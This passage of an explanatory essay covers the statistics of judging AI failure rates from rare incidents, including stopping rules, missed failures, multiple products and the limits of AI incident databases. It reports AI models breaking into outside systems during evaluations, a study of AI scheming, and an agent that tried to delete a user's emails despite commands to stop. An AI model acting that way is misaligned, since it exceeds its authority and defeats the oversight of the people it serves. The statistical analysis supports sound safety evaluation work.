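Counting every run with internet access may still overstate the opportunities to fail. In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after failing to solve the exercise as intended. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions against the correct target. The research model's target had shut down automatically. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried and failed to abandon the task. Counting only runs where the model had internet access and the intended solution was blocked would come closer to the real number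 of opportunities.

The simulation created that situation deliberately, which helps explain its much higher rates. Anthropic warned that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model seemed to believe that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use, so nobody can convert the 82% into a rate for everyday tasks.

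Mythos 5 caused one of the four real incidents, in a single run. Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluation runs for each model, so its real break-in rate is unknown. The simulation gives only a rough indication of how many comparable situations it met. If it caused harm in 82% of them, one incident would suggest one or two such situations, since with four the chance of at most one incident would be only 2%. If it caused harm in 21% of them, its rate in the AISI exercise, one incident would suggest about five situations, though as many as 24 would be plausible. Under either assumption, Mythos 5 faced a comparable opportunity in only a tiny fraction of the 141,006 runs.

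## How the failure was found and why it was reported

Suppose a log holds 10,000 genuine trials of the file-deleting assistant, and the only deletion came on the last one. The tester may have planned to run 10,000 trials or to continue until the assistant deleted a file. The log looks the same either way, but a frequentist will draw partly different conclusions depending on the plan.

### Testing until the first failure

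In a test of fixed length, the chance of exactly one failure is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). A tester who stops at the first failure can get this result in only one way, from n − 1 successes followed by a failure, which has a probability of

p × (1 − p)^(n−1).

The two formulas differ only by the factor n, which drops out of both the posterior and the Bayes factor.

The p-value for the developer's claim doesn't change either. Under the second plan, a result at least as bad for the claim is a first failure on trial n or earlier, which has the same probability as at least one failure in n trials.

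The upper limit on the failure rate does depend on the rule for stopping the test. If the number of trials, n, is fixed in advance, the one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which one failure or none would occur 5% of the time, which is 4.74/n. If the tester stops at the first failure, a result at least as good as the one observed is a run of at least n − 1 successes. At a failure rate of p, the probability of such a run is about exp(−np). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a limit of 3.0/n, the same as for a fixed test of n trials with no failures.

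| After one failure in 10,000 trials | Number of trials fixed in advance | Testing until the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor, critic's rate against developer's | 37 | 37 |
| p-value for the developer's claim | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-sided 95% upper limit | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Two-sided 95% interval | 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 2,700 |

Whether a tester can reject a rate as too high can therefore depend on when the tester planned to stop. If the true rate were 1 in 2,500, a fixed test of 10,000 trials would produce one failure or none about 9% of the time, so the tester can't reject that rate at the 5% level. A tester who stops at the first failure can reject it, because that failure would take at least 10,000 trials to appear only 1.8% of the time. The Bayes factor favours the critic's 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 2,500 by 5 to 1 under either plan.

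All this assumes that the tester reports the number of trials. Someone who keeps testing until the assistant fails will eventually find a failure at any rate above zero, so learning only that it failed gives a Bayes factor of 1. The evidence is the number of trials it took to get the failure, which averages 1,000,000 if the developer is right and 10,000 if the critic is right.

### The likelihood principle and the frequentist reply

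People who accept the *likelihood principle* think the plan shouldn't matter. According to the principle, within a given statistical model, the likelihoods contain all the evidence about an unknown rate, so two results with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions. Bayesian updating follows the principle if the choice of plan doesn't change the prior. Frequentist limits violate it because they depend on results that could have occurred but didn't.

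The statistician J. W. Pratt defended the idea with a story about an engineer whose voltmeter can't read above 100 volts. All the engineer's readings are below that, but a statistician demands a new analysis because the meter would have cut off anything higher. He drops the demand when the engineer mentions a second meter with a wider range, then renews it on learning that the second meter was out of order, even though no reading required it. Similarly, when a tester can't remember which plan they were following, the upper limit depends on which plan it was, even though the log is the same either way.

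Frequentists reply that a method's error rates are part of the evidence. The blog post *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) explains that, on this view, likelihood ratios measure only how well one hypothesis fits the data compared with another, not how reliable the comparison is. An earlier post, *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), says that a stopping rule changes what the test can show, so it is more than a private intention.

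A critic of the AI assistant could exploit this by recalculating the p-value after every deletion and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05. One deletion is enough if it occurs within the first 51,300 trials, two are enough within 355,000, three within 818,000, and so on. If the developer's claim is exactly true, the critic has about a 14% chance of rejecting it by 1.97 million trials, instead of the 5% that the threshold implies. If the trials could continue without limit, the critic would always reject the claim eventually.

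Bayes factors are less vulnerable to the same tactic. If the developer's claim is true, the average Bayes factor against it when the critic stops can't exceed 1, so no stopping rule can produce a factor of 20 or more against the claim more than one time in 20. In the running example, a critic who keeps testing until the factor reaches 20 would succeed only about 1.7% of the time. This limit holds only if the critic names the rival rate beforehand. It is also a guarantee about error rates, so a Bayesian who relies on it accepts part of the frequentist's argument.

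Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two seemingly reasonable assumptions in 1962, but later gave it up. According to *"Intentions" is the new code word for "error probabilities"* (2015), he objected that the principle permits interpretations that can be "seriously misleading with high probability". *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* defends the similar objection that ignoring the stopping rule allows a very unreliable experiment to provide strong confirmation.

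Backe, a philosopher of science, takes a position between the two camps. Backe would judge a procedure's reliability before the experiment, by how well it is expected to tell the hypotheses apart, and thinks some plans are bad enough that Bayesians should reject them too. This view seems the most practical for AI testing. A regulator designing a test has good reason to fix the stopping rule in advance, while a reader with the complete log can rely on the likelihoods.

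### Failures that nobody notices

A log with one known deletion may contain others that nobody spotted. Suppose somebody notices each deletion with probability d, independently of the rest. A trial then produces a *noticed* deletion with probability d × p, and the chance of exactly one noticed deletion is about

n × d × p × exp(−n × d × p).

This is the formula for exactly one failure with n replaced by d × n, the effective number of trials. With 100,000 trials and a 10% chance of noticing each deletion, the effective number is 10,000, and one noticed deletion gives a Bayes factor of 37 against the developer's claim. An analyst who assumed perfect detection would get 0.005, or 200 to 1 in the developer's favour.

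The reversal happens because we no longer know that the other 99,999 trials succeeded. At the critic's rate, we would expect ten deletions in this log. If the monitoring catches a tenth of them, the critic would predict one noticed deletion and nine unnoticed ones.

The Bayes factor for exactly one noticed failure crosses 1 at about 46,500 effective trials, so the deletion counts against the developer's claim if the monitoring catches less than 46.5% of deletions, and supports it if the monitoring catches more. The failure count can't be used to estimate d, the share of deletions caught, for the same reason that it can't be used to separate n from p. An auditor could estimate d by planting staged deletions in the log. If the monitoring flagged five of 50, the exact 95% interval for d would be 3.3% to 21.8%. The Bayes factor would then lie between 72 and 12, so the deletion would count against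 the claim throughout that range. The main risk is that staged deletions are easier to spot than real ones.

Even a deliberate search can miss failures. Anthropic's first search for break-ins, for example, missed the fourth incident. But long-established reporting systems can catch most incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one central system, and at least ten others contributed. If AI deletions were reported that reliably, one report in 100,000 trials would favour the developer by about 80 to 1.

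An analyst also needs to check what the developer's claim covers. Anthropic's published percentages, for example, include only the cases that its monitoring caught. Such a claim already accounts for d, so discounting the trials as well would correct for the same problem twice. The critic's rate would then also have to count only noticed failures.

### One failure among 50 systems

Now suppose that 50 companies each sell a file-managing assistant, each claims a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and each product has had 20,000 trials. If the claims are true, we should expect 0.02 deletions per product. One of the products then deletes a user's files, and a newspaper reports it.

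The 50 products have had a million trials between them, so even if every developer is right about the failure rate, the chance that at least one product deletes something is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. The newspaper would have written about whichever product it was. The p-value for the reported product alone, 1 − exp(−0.02) or about 0.02, therefore looks more significant than it is.

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller wrote in a 1989 paper on coincidences that almost any outrageous thing is likely to happen in a large enough sample. Physicists call a version of the problem the look-elsewhere effect. *Who is allowed to cheat* mentions it when discussing the search for the Higgs boson, in which researchers looked for a bump in their data.

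#### The frequentist correction

A frequentist corrects for the number of products that could have made the news. Here the exact correction raises the p-value from 0.02 to 0.63, the chance of at least one failure among all 50 products. The simpler Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. With either correction, one deletion is no longer significant. It would be significant only if each product had fewer than about 1,026 trials, which adds up to the familiar 51,300 across all 50.

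A second deletion by the same product would change the conclusion. The chance of two or more deletions in 20,000 trials at the claimed rate is about 0.0002, and multiplying that by 50 gives only 0.01.

The full correction applies if the critic picked this assistant because it failed, but the p-value of 0.02 would need no correction if the critic had named the assistant before anyone looked at the results. The number of products to count is also debatable, since the newspaper might equally have reported a chatbot that insulted a customer or a car that drove into a flood.

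#### The Bayesian answer

In a Bayesian analysis, exactly one deletion in 20,000 trials of the product gives a Bayes factor of 13.8 in favour of the critic's rate over the developer's, however many other products are on sale. The other products matter because their records help to set the prior.

Suppose each product has either the critic's rate or the claimed rate, and an observer who doesn't know how common the critic's rate is treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Judged alone, the failing product would have a 93% probability of having the critic's rate. But a product with that rate should delete files twice in 20,000 trials on average, and has only a 13.5% chance of never deleting any, compared with 98% at the claimed rate. If the other 49 products never delete files, few of them are likely to have the critic's rate, and the failing product's probability of having it drops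 to 24%.

The frequentist and the Bayesian therefore agree that the deletion is weaker evidence than it first appeared, but they would respond differently to news about the rest of the market. If ten other products had also deleted files, the Bonferroni correction for this product would not change, but the Bayesian would become more suspicious of it. The Bayesian's response is better if the products are similar, perhaps because they use the same underlying model. If they have little in common, 49 clean records are much weaker evidence about the fiftieth product. A newspaper reader who has seen one story and none of the clean records can't make the calculation.

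### What AI incident databases record

Anyone looking for a more complete record will probably turn to a public incident database. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors to review submissions, which are mostly news articles. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a larger monitor that uses language models to classify news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second. The OECD monitor also listed 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

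Both collections are growing quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 the year before. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, according to the same report. It also warns that the AI Incident Database is skewed towards English-language media and highly visible incidents.

The organisations behind the data acknowledge that they miss many incidents. The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes those reported in the media and academic publications as probably only a small subset of the total. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) adds that undercounting is likely to be worse in regions with less media coverage. In Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, explains that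 journalists cover only some incidents and that contributors submit only some of those. Atherton attributes part of the recent rise in reported incidents to closer media scrutiny of AI.

#### How much goes missing

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, which allows a rare check on incident databases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while the database never had more than four incidents and had none in over half the months. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, so the database was also a poor guide to when collisions were more common. Some of the gap is legitimate, because a scraped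 bumper doesn't necessarily belong in a record of AI harms.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. The effects of these filters multiply, which can make d very small. If each filter let through half the cases, one failure in 64 would reach the database.

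Suppose the assistant has had a million trials and the database contains exactly one deletion. If each filter passed half the cases, there would be about 15,600 effective trials, and the Bayes factor would be 21 in favour of the critic. If each filter passed 80%, about 26% of failures would reach the database, and the same entry would favour the developer by nearly 2 billion to 1. Mengesha and colleagues rate each type of incident's chance of inclusion only as high, moderate or low, which is far too coarse to choose between these results.

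For the same reason, an empty database is weak evidence in a product's favor. If one deletion in 1,000 reached the database, a million trials at the failure rate the critic claims would still produce no entries about 90% of the time.

#### Which failures become news

News coverage also depends on the kind of failure. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals, argues that databases drawn from the news are likely to over-represent novel, emotive or deadly incidents and to miss technical ones. In one entry in the AI Incident Database, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete emails belonging to a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. The same failure would probably not have made the news if the emails had belonged to an ordinary office worker.

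If editors prefer novel stories, a report of at least one failure can favour the developer's rate over a higher one. This couldn't happen if they were equally likely to print the story at either rate. Suppose they would print it half the time if deletions were almost unheard of, but only a tenth of the time if 100 had already happened. With a million trials, the chance of a story is about 32% at the developer's rate and 10% at the critic's, so the story favours the developer's rate by about 3 to 1.

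Editors' own research also affects the count. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, with a large cluster from Kosovo. Coverage of manipulated media around an election there had prompted Atherton to search older local reports. The cluster reflects that search, and Atherton warns against reading it as a measure of how often such harms occur in Kosovo.

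#### Entries, failures and rates

One database entry can represent many failures. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) propose treating repeated failures of the same system as variants of a known incident, because a popular language model can make the same mistake with thousands of people. One entry from the summer of 2026 covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake.

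The opposite error occurs when one failure produces several entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor is likely to record articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases linking chatbots to self-harm in 2025 and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

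The same study shows that reports of a failure can increase while its estimated rate falls. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how many US conversations with chatbots were about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They combined OpenAI's published percentages with figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, its share of web traffic among AI platforms and the proportion of its users in the US. They estimated that the harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The estimated failure rate therefore fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's.

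Mandatory reporting would help, but current laws are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues note that the rules in California and New York apply to only a few leading developers, cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require the reports to be made public. A user's deleted folder would normally be far too minor to qualify, so outsiders will still depend on the user to complain and on someone else to take an interest in the complaint.
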